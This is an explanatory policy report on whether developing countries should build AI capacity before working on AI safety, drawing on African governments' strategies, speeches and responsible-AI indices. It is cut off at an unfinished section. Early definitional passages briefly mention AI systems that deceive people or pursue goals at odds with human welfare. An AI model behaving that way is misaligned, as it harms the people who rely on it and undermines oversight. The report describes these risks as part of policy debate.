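# Is AI safety a concern only rich countries can afford? The capacity-first argument and its critics

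## What does the argument say, and who makes it?

The capacity-first argument is that governments of developing countries (here, low- and middle-income countries) should build AI capacity before they work on AI safety. AI capacity means the electricity, connectivity, computing power, data, skilled people and institutions that a country needs to build, adapt or use AI. AI safety means work to prevent harm from AI systems, from everyday errors to loss of human control, though people in the debate disagree about exactly what the term covers. Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian banker whose foundation gives start-up money to young African entrepreneurs, expressed a similar view bluntly at a CNN event in London in November 2025. He said that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while its people still lack ordinary access to electricity.

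Elumelu was talking about AI as a whole. The Tony Elumelu Foundation's *Our Founder, Tony O. Elumelu CFR's Full Remarks on CNN's Global Perspective* records his side of the session, which covered private investment and which foreign powers Africa should align with. He had just returned from a conversation in Riyadh about AI, and he brought up electricity to show how much infrastructure the continent lacks. He never mentioned safety. Taken literally, his sentence means postponing buying AI, teaching it and writing strategies for it, as well as considering its dangers.

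He probably did not mean it literally. In October 2025 he had asked for Africa to have "a seat at the table" where AI governance takes shape, according to TheCable's *Elumelu to African leaders fix electricity channel pension funds into manufacturing infrastructure*. After Riyadh he wrote in Heirs Holdings' *The Inequality Gap Threatens to Dim Africa’s Bright AI Future* that the talk of AI's potential was exciting, and that he kept wondering whether the technology could close the gap between Africa and the rest of the world. Overall, he seems to believe that electricity decides who gains from AI, which is a claim about capacity and leaves open where safety fits.

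The shortage he describes is real but varies by country. Global Voices' *A lack of electricity and internet access hinders AI adoption* (2026) cites International Energy Agency figures that almost 600 million Africans, 43 percent of the population, had no electricity in 2025. In Niger, Chad and South Sudan, more than 80 percent of people live in areas without reliable electricity. South Africa, Ghana and Kenya have connected a larger share, but South African homes, businesses and hospitals still face daily power cuts. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, an internet connection costs over a quarter of a month's salary.

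The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) also puts energy and infrastructure first. UNDP's *Africa’s AI Moment* lists what the continent needs to control, from graphics processors, data centres and secure grids to policies that protect citizens' data and dignity. It therefore treats protective policies as part of capacity. A useful name for them is safety capacity, meaning the part of AI capacity that a country uses to test systems, set conditions on their use, and detect and respond to failures. Under that definition, a country cannot finish building capacity before it starts on safety, because the two overlap.

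### What "safety" refers to, and where the agenda came from

The argument depends heavily on which harms a speaker means by "safety". Model risk comes from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help with a cyberattack. Deployment risk comes from how someone uses a system in a particular place, where it might fail in a local language or produce a decision that nobody can appeal. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of African governments' AI speeches and strategies, divide the field by time and remedy instead. Their "proximate" safety covers disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime from systems already in use, which national regulators can partly manage. Their "structural" safety covers the concentration of power in a few states or companies, weakened democratic accountability, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human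 welfare. The advice to postpone safety sounds most reasonable when safety means only the risk from such advanced systems, and much less reasonable when it also covers harms like a benefits office's software wrongly assessing half its applicants.

Much of the official safety agenda developed around frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to monitor these models. The institutes are public bodies that test AI systems and advise government on their risks. Britain and the United States both announced theirs in November 2023, and Britain has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

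The summits on this agenda began that same month, when Britain hosted governments and companies at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration there that focused on frontier models and the possibility of catastrophic harm. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the African signatories. South Korea and Britain ran the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments there, and ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their work on the science of AI safety, which led to an international network of safety institutes. France chaired the Paris summit of February 2025 with India, and devoted much more of the programme to investment, jobs and AI for public benefit. The United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement. India hosted the next summit in 2026.

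Critics of the capacity-first view respond with the exclusion argument, which holds that safety agendas ignore developing countries because those countries were absent when others set them. *From Divide to Delivery*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that most governance frameworks come out of Washington, Brussels and Beijing, so governments of the Global South have no say in whether, for example, crop disease detection ranks above automated trading. On this view, a badly chosen agenda is a reason for poor countries to join the talks and change it.

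Both sides argue in terms of affordability. *The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate*, an opinion piece in Rwanda's main English-language daily, The New Times, holds that countries still building their digital base should take part in arguments about AI risk. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* raises a problem for the capacity-first side. Public debt leaves many of these governments little money for expensive AI industrial policy, so they may be unable to build the capacity that is supposed to come first, though better governance would help businesses adopt AI at lower cost.

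### Safety can wait

The capacity-first label covers three claims, and each depends on different evidence. The sequence claim is that safety matters but comes later. The responsibility claim is that safety is the job of the countries and companies that build the most capable systems. The suspicion claim is that safety talk keeps poor countries poor, whatever the intent behind it.

The argument for building capacity first rests on scarcity. A government short of teachers, nurses and power stations has few engineers and little official attention to spare, so time spent on a risk that may never arrive is taken from urgent needs. Iluobe and Selvan describe this reasoning, without accepting it, as treating safety like a luxury good, something people buy once they have met their basic needs. They see some merit in it but raise two objections. First, disinformation, surveillance misuse and job losses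 are already present in Africa, so safety is unlike a purchase that can wait. They cite altered audio clips that helped inflame ethnic tension around Kenya's 2022 elections. Second, they argue that the trade-off is partly manufactured, since large technology firms influence which issues governments treat as priorities.

Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister, is the most senior politician whose words fit the sequence version. "Our slumber worries me more than AI" is a 2026 headline from the Ethiopian Broadcasting Corporation, which Iluobe and Selvan use as an epigraph. Its plain meaning is that he fears falling behind more than he fears the technology itself, though a headline does not establish which dangers of AI he was weighing or whether he meant to dismiss them. That plain meaning matches the rest of his record. He told the African Union summit in February 2026 that Ethiopia had founded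 Africa's first AI institute in 2020, according to *Ethiopia Sets Sight on AI Leadership in Africa* (2026) from the state news agency, ENA. An African Union press release reports him saying at a continental policy dialogue that Ethiopians had chosen not to remain "passive consumers of imported innovation". In April the Union made him its champion for AI and digital health, as ENA's *PM Abiy Appointed AU Champion for AI and Digital Health* (2026) reports, which gives his view some weight beyond Ethiopia.

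Elumelu wants electricity before AI, while Abiy wants AI now, and his government is pursuing it without waiting for universal electricity. Ethiopia does address safety on paper. Iluobe and Selvan, who read and coded each document by hand, rated the country's speeches low on safety and its national strategy medium to high. The speeches may simply suit their audiences, or the strategy may promise more than anyone intends to carry out. The coding can't settle which, because it measures what governments publish, not what they do. Some of the criticism Abiy gets at home is about the capacity plan itself. In Addis Fortune (2026), the commentator Kinfe Yilma objected to the prime minister's plans for an AI university within months and five million new coders, which he saw as hype and a reversal of the government's own decision to open no more universities.

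A 2026 column in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, apparently called cautious talk about AI a privilege of developed nations and argued that poorer countries need the technology for farming, diagnosis and schooling too badly to wait for perfect rules. This report relies on a machine-written summary of the column (Smith, *AI Pessimism is a Luxury the Global South Cannot Afford*), which guesses at parts of the argument and so is thin evidence of what the columnist wrote. *AI as Magical cure* (Faizan, 2026) draws a similar contrast between Western talk of safeguards and the hopes of the Global South. The newspaper appears to have run a version of that essay in April 2026, and that may be the column Smith summarizes.

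"Fear is a privilege," Payal Arora, who holds a chair in Inclusive AI Cultures at Utrecht University, told the Egyptian news site Ahram Online in an article of the same title. She said that people in many Western societies dwell on what they might lose, while people in the Global South look at what they might gain. In an essay for Imminent, the research centre of the translation company Translated, she draws on two decades of fieldwork, from Brazilian favelas to Indian classrooms. She calls the people she met "rational optimists" because they have long lived with corruption, poverty and joblessness and see AI as a new tool to use against them.

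This is strong evidence about the feelings of many users, but much weaker evidence about what a ministry should do, because people can be right to welcome a tool and still be unable to tell when it gives them a wrong diagnosis. Arora does not claim otherwise. She argues against despair about digital technology in general, and in *The privilege of pessimism*, Arora (2025) grants that fears about new technology are legitimate and asks for them to reflect more people's experience. The introduction to the D+C interview *Why the Global South can’t afford tech pessimism* notes that AI tools vastly underrepresent the realities of people in the Global South. That complaint supports the exclusion argument as much as it supports its opponents.

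### Safety is someone else's job

None of the speakers above fully endorses the responsibility version, and two lean against it. Elumelu wants Africa to have a say in rules that others write, and Abiy does not want Ethiopia merely to receive what others make. Still, the version follows easily from who builds what. Africa accounts for less than 0.5 percent of the world's machine learning and large language model production, a figure Iluobe and Selvan take from the Financial Times. A government with no frontier developer on its territory cannot order changes to how anyone trains a frontier model, and it did not create the hazard. Developing countries have long made a similar argument in climate negotiations, that the largest historical emitters should act first and pay most.

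Iluobe and Selvan concede part of the premise, writing that structural risks are beyond the reach of national parliaments and presidents acting alone. But they draw the opposite conclusion, that African governments should press for a place in the international bodies that handle such risks. Only one African country belongs to the network of safety institutes. The responsibility version of the argument also leaves out deployment risk. A company in California or Hangzhou may have trained the model, but the ministry that buys it decides whether it will screen loan applicants or patients, and in which languages, so local decisions create deployment risk even when the risks in the model itself originate abroad.

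### Safety talk holds poor countries back

The clearest statement of the suspicion version is in Chinese. HK01's *西方敘事下 南南合作是全球南方訴求實現機制* (2026) is a Hong Kong news site's reprint of a journal article on cooperation among countries of the Global South under "Western narratives". It argues that the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk and sets strict compliance requirements for the high-risk ones, makes European ideas of safety, transparency and responsibility a condition of selling there. Firms from developing countries that lack the staff to comply then face an extra barrier, under rules that look neutral because they apply to everyone. The article calls Western concerns with risk and rights reasonable in themselves, but says they fit badly with what poorer countries need most.

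A companion opinion piece, *AI時代——「全球南方」正在走出依附困局*, adds an account of how such rules spread. The EU's market is so large that firms and regulators elsewhere have to take its standards into account, which lawyers call the Brussels effect. Countries with few resources end up as passive recipients of these rules. Both pieces favour China's approach to AI governance and conclude that the Global South should help write the rules. Neither recommends ignoring safety. The suspicion version and the exclusion argument therefore identify the same problem but differ on whether the existing safety agenda is worth repairing.

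Not everyone who voices the suspicion accepts the sequence version. *AI needs guardrails, not gatekeepers*, an October 2026 opinion piece in the Chinese state-run Global Times whose writer identifies as a resident of the Global South, accuses the West of using the AI race to hold back Chinese innovation. Its evidence includes American and European tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have little to do with AI safety and nothing to do with poor countries' firms. Yet it praises China for putting "rules first, scale second", the reverse of capacity first. China is distrusted too. When it proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025, Kibria responded in *Why the Global South should rewrite AI's colonial code*, a column in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star, that the offer recalled how great powers had acted in the past.

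## What do governments still building AI capacity put first?

A banker, a prime minister and a few columnists support the capacity-first argument, but their support doesn't show how many governments follow it. Iluobe and Selvan tried to find out for Africa. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten states and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks that thirteen countries had made public by mid-2026, and the African Union's Continental AI Strategy.

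They rated each strategy by hand on its tone, the weight it gives to development, the prominence of safety, and its detail on institutions, monitoring and enforcement. "Safety" here includes ethics, governance and risk management generally, so a strategy could score well on safety without mentioning the most capable systems. They decided against using software to sort the texts by topic because African governments have made so few statements mainly about AI, in such varied forms and languages, that the results would have been unstable.

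### Every strategy promotes development, but they differ on safety

All thirteen national strategies rated High on development. Nigeria ties AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub, and Senegal builds AI into its national development agenda. Benin and Mauritania, which have less digital capacity, are just as ambitious. On safety, two countries rated High, four Medium-High, one Medium and six Low. The table compares these ratings with those Iluobe and Selvan gave to speeches and statements. A dash means they did not rate that kind of document.

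| | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches | Speech posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance Advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Ethiopia | Medium-High | Low | Development Champion |
| Ghana | Medium-High | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Kenya | Medium-High | Medium-High | Governance Advocate |
| Rwanda | Medium-High | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
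| African Union | Medium-High | Medium-High | Governance Advocate |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-High | Governance Advocate |
| Benin | Low | – | – |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Egypt | Low | – | – |
| Mauritania | Low | – | – |
| Senegal | Low | – | – |
| Zambia | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Uganda | – | Low | Development Champion |

The ratings don't show that ambition for development crowds out safety. Every country rated High on development, so that rating cannot explain why Nigeria wrote at length about risk and Senegal did not. Morocco and Nigeria also rated High on safety, and Nigeria's strategy contains a formal framework for assessing and categorising risks.

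Iluobe and Selvan do not test the claim that safety should come later. They measured how prominent each subject is, not the order in which a government means to tackle them. A ministry could give the two subjects equally long chapters but plan to build the data centre next year and set up the regulator at the end of the decade.

The Continental AI Strategy, which the African Union's ministers adopted in July 2024, includes both building capability and reducing risks among its five areas of focus. The other three are using AI's benefits, attracting investment and cooperating across borders. The strategy received a Medium-High rating on safety, the same as Kenya, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia.

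### What leaders emphasise when they speak

Iluobe and Selvan sorted the speakers into three groups. Development Champions (Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda) present AI mainly as a source of growth and investment and say little about risk. Governance Advocates (Kenya, South Africa, Morocco and the African Union) put more weight on ethics, regulation and responsible use. Strategic Balancers (Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda) have strong ambitions for development but also say a fair amount about governance.

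Even the Governance Advocates want AI for growth. Kenya's and South Africa's speeches rated High on development, and only Morocco's rated Medium. According to Iluobe and Selvan, Morocco has stressed the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country, in both its policy framework and its public statements.

Nine countries appear in both sets of documents. Safety was less prominent in speeches than in strategies for four of them (Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia), equally prominent for another four, and more prominent for South Africa. Only Ethiopia fell from the upper part of the scale to the bottom.

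The gap between Abiy Ahmed's speeches and Ethiopia's strategy mostly shows how much the choice of document matters. Someone could accurately quote the speeches as proof that Ethiopia puts capacity first, or the strategy as proof of the opposite. Iluobe and Selvan warn of an "abundance bias" towards ambitious promises in strategies, so the speeches may be the better guide to what a leader will spend effort on. But the evidence for that is thin, because 35 documents across ten states and the African Union is only about three each.

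### Risks from concentrated power and advanced AI get little space

When governments discuss safety, they nearly always mean harms from systems already in use, which Iluobe and Selvan call proximate. Structural risks, which in their study include dependence on foreign technology, get little attention in strategies or speeches and are peripheral in the Continental AI Strategy.

The two labels are Iluobe and Selvan's own, though the structural one has a precedent. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that AI can cause harm without an accident or deliberate misuse, by changing incentives and the balance of power. Iluobe and Selvan don't rank one category above the other, and they note that harms in each category worsen those in the other. Widespread disinformation, for example, weakens the public oversight that might stop a government or company from gathering too much power.

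They offer a practical explanation for the imbalance. Proximate harms fit laws that governments already have, and their victims complain. These harms also affect politicians directly, as when someone fakes a video of a minister. The harms of concentrated power are more diffuse and harder to write into law, so even a government that worries about them may not know what to do.

The finding is probably right about loss of control over advanced systems but less secure about power and dependence. Kenya's strategy lists "data colonialism" and the power of large platforms among its governance challenges. By Iluobe and Selvan's own definition, these look like structural risks, because they concern foreign companies' control over data and markets. Yet Iluobe and Selvan mention them while presenting Kenya as an example of attention to proximate risks. Their findings say structural risks get "little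 attention", which fits the Kenyan case better than their conclusion that such risks "seemingly" get none.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge most of the study's limits. It covers only public statements, not budgets. They left out some speeches because of language and translation, and they counted only occasions when AI was the main subject, so a finance minister's passing remark about data centres would not be included.

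The ratings have other weaknesses. The same two people designed the categories and applied them, and they report no test of whether other readers would have given the same ratings. Twelve of the thirteen national strategies were rated "substantive", the top category, for institutional detail, which suggests that the scale could not distinguish serious plans from ones that were merely long. The introduction mentions twelve countries' strategies, while the method section and the table list thirteen, but this does not affect the ratings.

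Language may also partly explain the Low ratings. Five of the six countries whose strategies were rated Low (Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt and Mauritania) have French or Arabic as an official language. Morocco's High rating counts against that explanation, and the governments may simply have written less about risk. It would still be worth having a second team, working in French and Arabic, repeat the ratings.

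The number of strategies is less of a problem. *Bridging the Gap*, by the Kenyan law and technology organisation Lawyers Hub, counts about fifteen African states with formally adopted AI frameworks and 24 more with drafts, so thirteen strategies is not far short of all that were available. Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that their sample overrepresents the governments most engaged with AI, so safety may get even less attention in the rest of the continent.

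### Evidence of what governments have done

The best source on what governments do is the Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores countries on their laws and policies, whether these have been put into practice, and the work of civil society. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, published the first edition in 2024. In the index, only 26.8 percent of the African countries assessed showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, a figure often cited in this debate. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) gives the count as 11 of 41 countries.

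Even that low figure overstates what governments were doing. A country counted if researchers found evidence of any one of three things: a government framework, a government action or an initiative by someone outside government. A country could therefore qualify through a university project even if its ministries had done nothing. This matters especially in Africa, where civil society groups and universities do an outsized share of the work, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *The Outsized Role of African Civil Society and Universities*. Even Kenya, the only African country with evidence of all three, was credited partly for a passage in its Digital Masterplan on the need for a future national AI plan that would keep systems safe and secure.

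The second edition of the index was released in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. It covers 135 countries, 39 of them African, with evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. Africa's average score was 22 out of 100, the lowest of any region, against about 35 worldwide. Of the African countries, only Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco scored above the world average.

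*Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the Global Center on AI Governance's announcement of the results, contains the most direct evidence on what African governments put first. They have implemented 65.52 percent of their policy frameworks on labour and skills, which includes training people to use AI, but only 20.45 percent of those on ethics and sustainability, the field where they have written the most policy. A skills framework is therefore about three times as likely to have been implemented. The Index treats trust and safety as a separate field from ethics and sustainability, and the announcement gives no African rate for trust and safety, so this is good evidence about capacity and only indirect evidence about safety.

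Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria have also recently adopted new AI safety measures, according to Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026). Ethiopia's inclusion is some reason to think that its strategy was more than symbolic, whatever its leaders emphasise in speeches. Côte d'Ivoire's inclusion suggests that Iluobe and Selvan's Low rating, which describes a document, may not reflect everything the government does. But across the African countries in the Index, nearly 80 percent of the topics assessed still have no framework, and under 5 percent have a fully binding one.

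Senegal comes closest to the pattern expected under the capacity-first argument. According to PressAfrik's *Gouvernance de l'IA en Afrique de l'Ouest*, a French-language report on the results, Senegal scored 46.2 for the use of AI in public services and 43.28 for labour and skills, but 19.74 for ethics and sustainability and 15.85 for inclusion and diversity. Ghana's scores are much more even, at 49.86 for public services and 47.87 for ethics and sustainability.

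A government's stated support for AI governance doesn't guarantee good conduct. The Global Center documented cases of "unacceptable-risk" AI, its term for the most harmful uses, in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. Iluobe and Selvan had assigned each of these countries to a different one of their three postures.

### Is the gap about safety, or about everything?

The Lawyers Hub count comes from a separate exercise, the Africa AI Governance Index 2026. Working in their home countries, 97 fellows scored all 54 African states on 80 indicators. Every region of the continent scored highest on strategy and vision and lowest on implementation. Independent oversight bodies, systems for checking progress and money set aside by law were all rare.

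If governments seldom fund or staff any part of their AI plans, an unfunded safety chapter may reflect a general weakness in delivery and be poor evidence that they neglect safety in particular. The Global Center's figures on skills suggest that governments do set some priorities, though training courses are also cheaper and easier to launch than a regulator. The Global Index favours the explanation from weak delivery, attributing differences between countries to administrative, technical and financial capacity rather than political ambition, according to Le360.

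Both indices come from organisations that want stronger AI governance, and the Global Center describes its index as a research and advocacy initiative. That index has funding from the Canadian and British governments, and its indicators draw on the principles of UNESCO and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Someone who suspects that safety talk serves the West could fairly ask whether poor countries are being judged by standards that others set. But Lawyers Hub based its index on African frameworks, including the Continental AI Strategy and the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and data protection. It also found that governments write far more policy than they carry out.

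### Governments outside Africa

India gives safety a visible place in its AI policy but leans towards growth. The seven principles in the AI governance guidelines that its IT ministry published in November 2025 include "innovation over restraint" and one on safety, resilience and sustainability. The guidelines rely mainly on existing law and don't propose a separate AI act for now. In February 2026 the minister responsible, Ashwini Vaishnaw, commented on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks that experts write for a group of governments. He called safety and security critical priorities, and said that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and "institutional readiness". In the same statement he listed fair access to computing power and data as essential, which is more revealing than his support for safety, since a minister endorsing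 a safety report is unlikely to play safety down.

Brazil has gone further in writing rules. In July 2024 its government announced a plan to invest about 23 billion reais in AI, and that December its Senate passed a bill that sorts AI systems by risk. Brazil ranks 11th in the Global Index with a score of 63.3, ahead of Canada (55.17) and the United States (53.34). Nigeria's 45.93 is slightly higher than Singapore's 45.21 and China's 43.58. Countries score higher on the Index for rules that protect human rights, so it would be a poor measure of which countries can test a frontier model. Even so, a middle-income country can evidently write more protective rules than some of the countries that build the technology.

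Richer countries still score higher on average, with the Global Center reporting a mean of 55 for the Global North and 27 for the Global South. Between its two editions, the average number of responsible AI topics that national frameworks cover rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the North. The Center presents the South as growing faster, at 88 percent against 35 percent, but the gap widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4. Southern frameworks are also more often non-binding, at 78 percent against 42 percent in the North. More Southern frameworks are on the way, since strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

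Richer countries also commonly put skills ahead of protection. Of the 135 countries in the Global Index, 72 have a framework for retraining workers or raising their skills, but only 39 have one that protects workers from AI harms. Seventy-one have a framework for teaching people about AI, while 55 have one on children's rights.

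## Is it right to put capacity first?

Many governments do more about AI skills than about AI safety, but that doesn't make the policy right. Its defenders rarely set out their reasoning in full, so the version below combines their separate remarks into one argument and adds the points that would help their case most.

1. Specialists and public money are scarce, so whatever goes to safety comes out of something else.
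2. Gaps in basic services, above all electricity, cost lives now.
3. A country that builds no frontier models neither causes the risks of those models nor can reduce them.
4. Rules that a government writes before it has an AI industry may stop local firms from starting.
5. A country can borrow the results of tests that richer countries run on the same systems.

Therefore, a developing-country government should build AI capacity first and turn to safety later. The argument doesn't need all five premises. Scarcity and urgent need would be enough to justify a delay if safety work achieved very little, and the other premises are mostly reasons to think it achieves little.

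### Specialists and money are scarce

The figures on skills strongly support this premise. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) estimates that fewer than 5 percent of people in low-income countries have basic digital skills, compared with 66 percent in high-income countries. Fewer than 1 percent have advanced skills. Some countries also lose the specialists they train. In Nigeria, Bangladesh, Lebanon and Ukraine, three to four times as much talent leaves as arrives.

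Computing power is even more unevenly spread. High-income countries host 77 percent of the world's capacity in co-location data centres, where companies rent space for their servers. Lower-middle-income countries host 5 percent and low-income countries less than 0.1 percent. For data centres geared to AI, *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) attributes 67 percent of identified 2024 capacity to the United States and 93 percent to the ten largest national markets. Africa has just over 140 large data centres, and *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) places 64 of them in South Africa, 28 in Nigeria and 19 in Kenya.

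Individual researchers face the shortage too. An essay from the Washington think tank Brookings cites a study of data scientists on Zindi, an African data science platform. Only 1 percent had graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, on their own premises. Another 4 percent paid for them through the cloud, and the other 95 percent used ordinary laptops or free online tools with usage limits.

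Internet access also varies greatly with income. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 93 percent of people in high-income countries use the internet and 86 percent are covered by 5G, against 32 percent and 4 percent in low-income countries. In the least developed countries, the median price of a mobile data plan is 6.1 percent of average income, three times the usual affordability target. A year earlier, ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) put internet use in low-income countries at 23 percent. ITU revises its past estimates with each edition, so use did not necessarily rise by nine points in a year.

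Specialists are scarce, but scarcity alone doesn't determine where a government should assign them. An airline short of engineers still keeps some of them on inspection, while an airline that has no aircraft yet has nothing to inspect. Which airline a developing country more closely resembles depends on how much AI people there already use.

Scarcity is a better argument against new institutions. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity and digital governance, describes research that recommends strengthening the institutions that already govern neighbouring fields. Data protection authorities are an obvious candidate in many African countries. *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a mapping by CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, counts 44 African countries with data protection laws and 37 with working authorities.

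These authorities, however, are generally overburdened and underfunded, according to Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa*. It reports that even South Africa's regulator, one of the best resourced, struggles to keep skilled staff. Uganda's data protection office found that only about 10 percent of the people who handle personal data have specialised training, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Warns of Severe Data Protection Skills Shortage As Digital Transformation Accelerates* (2025). In *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025), a survey across several African countries, most respondents had limited familiarity with AI policy. A government that makes its data protection authority responsible for AI without adding staff will probably get very little oversight.

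### Basic gaps cost lives now

The World Bank (2026) and four other international agencies estimate that 655 million people had no electricity in 2024, more than 560 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Two billion people cook with polluting fuels, and the smoke in their homes contributes to some 3 million deaths a year, far more than anyone has attributed to AI.

Progress has also slowed. About 89 million people gained electricity in 2024, but population growth absorbed most of the gain, so the number without it fell by only 11.5 million, according to SEforALL (2026), an international organisation that works on energy access. In rural sub-Saharan Africa, the number without power has risen from 376 million to 447 million since 2010. SEforALL's *Universal Electricity Access by 2030* projects that 644 million people will still lack electricity at the end of the decade.

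This premise has the most moral force, but it supports a different conclusion. The deaths come from cooking smoke, and clean stoves would prevent them, while a data centre would not. Many households near a power line stay unconnected because they can't afford the connection fee or the wiring, and an AI strategy doesn't change that either. A government that took the premise seriously would postpone much of its AI spending along with its safety work, as Elumelu's remark, taken literally, implies.

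Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the UN, made a similar point to a panel on African AI safety in Delhi in February 2026, arguing that building hospitals, paying teachers and installing reliable grids would solve many problems better than AI does. Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's envoy on technology, answered that AI can serve those same goals, citing Kenya's use of it to manage energy distribution. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) records the session, though its summary appears to be machine-written and may not keep the speakers' exact words. Thigo's answer is a good defence of building AI capacity, but it makes the benefit depend on the systems working properly, which somebody has to check.

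International public finance for clean energy in developing countries came to 24.6 billion dollars in 2024, and the least developed countries received only 3.7 billion of it, 11 percent less than the year before. Cancelling a small testing team would free too little money to make a visible difference to that shortfall. Most people who could test a medical chatbot would otherwise be writing software, teaching or running other government systems, not wiring villages, so safety work competes mainly with those jobs for staff.

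### Is safety a luxury good?

The idea that safety is a luxury good comes from scarcity and urgent need. Economists call something a luxury good if people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. The term describes how people spend, and a poor household may spend too little on things it badly needs, such as medicine. Even if AI safety were a luxury good, poor countries would have reason to buy a little of it rather than put it off entirely.

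Iluobe and Selvan's first objection was that the main harms are already here. Their examples include attempts to influence Ghana's presidential election with generative AI, which OpenAI documented in 2025. Other cases are more ordinary. A participant in the Nigerian focus groups behind *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (2026) said fraud detection tools sometimes flag legitimate transactions. Okolo told the Delhi panel about automated grading systems that had harmed students at African universities.

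These cases show that not all the risks are far off, but they don't show how large the harms are. Okolo complained that databases of AI incidents barely cover Africa, and that a search for "Africa" in one of them led to material on African Americans. The lack of records therefore isn't evidence that little is going wrong, but it also means nobody can show that AI harms deserve more attention than, say, unsafe water. On present evidence, the objection shows that some safety work is worth doing now, but not how much.

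Okolo's experience supports their second objection, that technology firms help to create the trade-off. In her research for the World Bank, she found suppliers pressing African governments to buy AI products that they often didn't need and that often didn't work as promised. The World Bank's report on capacity names connectivity, computing power, local data and skills as the four foundations for AI. Safety isn't among them, though the foreword mentions managing risks. The Bank consulted Meta, Microsoft and Peking University for the report, but this is weak evidence of influence, since anyone writing about AI infrastructure would want to talk to the companies that build it.

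Firms aren't the only source of pressure to adopt AI. Thigo said that governments have little room to refuse it because their young people already use it heavily. Iluobe and Selvan also claim more in their conclusion than their evidence supports. They first write that outside influence "partly" produces the neglect of safety, but by the end they call the trade-off "largely artificial". Evidence that companies lobby for adoption doesn't show that safety work takes no resources. A ministry with few engineers would have to choose how to use them even if no company lobbied it.

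### The risks originate elsewhere

The claim that most developing countries don't cause the risks of frontier models is close to correct. According to the World Bank, Argentina, China and India are the only middle-income countries that have created notable AI models, and Argentina's share is 0.1 percent of the total. Low-income countries play a marginal role. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) suggests that this won't change soon, since North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region host more than 90 percent of leading firms' projected AI computing capacity.

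Poorer countries can be harmed by AI risks they did little to create, so they still have reason to take them seriously. They can also reduce some of these risks, since a ministry can refuse to buy a system, limit its use or make the supplier fix it.

Iluobe and Selvan also argue that a government will find its infrastructure, standards and suppliers hard to change once it has chosen them, so postponing the question leaves it fewer options later. This is plausible, but they give no example of a government already stuck with its AI choices in this way. The same reasoning counts against acting too early, because a country that adopts rules before it understands the technology may find them hard to change too.

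### Early rules may block local firms

There is much less evidence for this premise than its popularity suggests. Gruver-Barr and LaForge (2023), in *Minding the AI Power Gap*, warned that licensing requirements for AI models would favour large established companies and make it harder for start-ups to enter the market. They gave no data, and they were not arguing for putting capacity first, since they wanted developing countries to have an equal say in AI governance.

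The reasoning behind the warning is sound but incomplete. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, so a firm of ten people may need the same legal advice as a firm of ten thousand. Local AI firms are also few and poorly funded. Low- and middle-income countries other than China and India have 48 percent of the world's people, but 4 percent of its AI start-ups and less than 1 percent of the money invested in AI start-ups. A costly licence could easily put one of these firms out of business.

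The burden on local start-ups is a good reason to avoid certain rules, but not to avoid safety work in general. A ministry can test an AI system before buying it without burdening local start-ups, unless one of them is the seller. Most firms in poorer countries adapt models that others have built, so a rule about training frontier models would not apply to them. A local firm that wants to sell in Europe has to meet the EU's requirements even if its own government has none.

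Lesotho passed a data protection law in 2011 and more than a decade later had still not appointed the commission meant to enforce it. A law like that obliges firms to comply but leaves them nobody to ask for guidance, and it does little to protect citizens. Some people in countries with little regulatory capacity also see the absence of rules as a problem in itself. One participant in the Nigerian focus groups said that the country "is not yet ready for AI" but also worried about a "regulatory vacuum". That participant evidently didn't think the shortage of capacity made rules less urgent.

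### Borrowing tests from abroad

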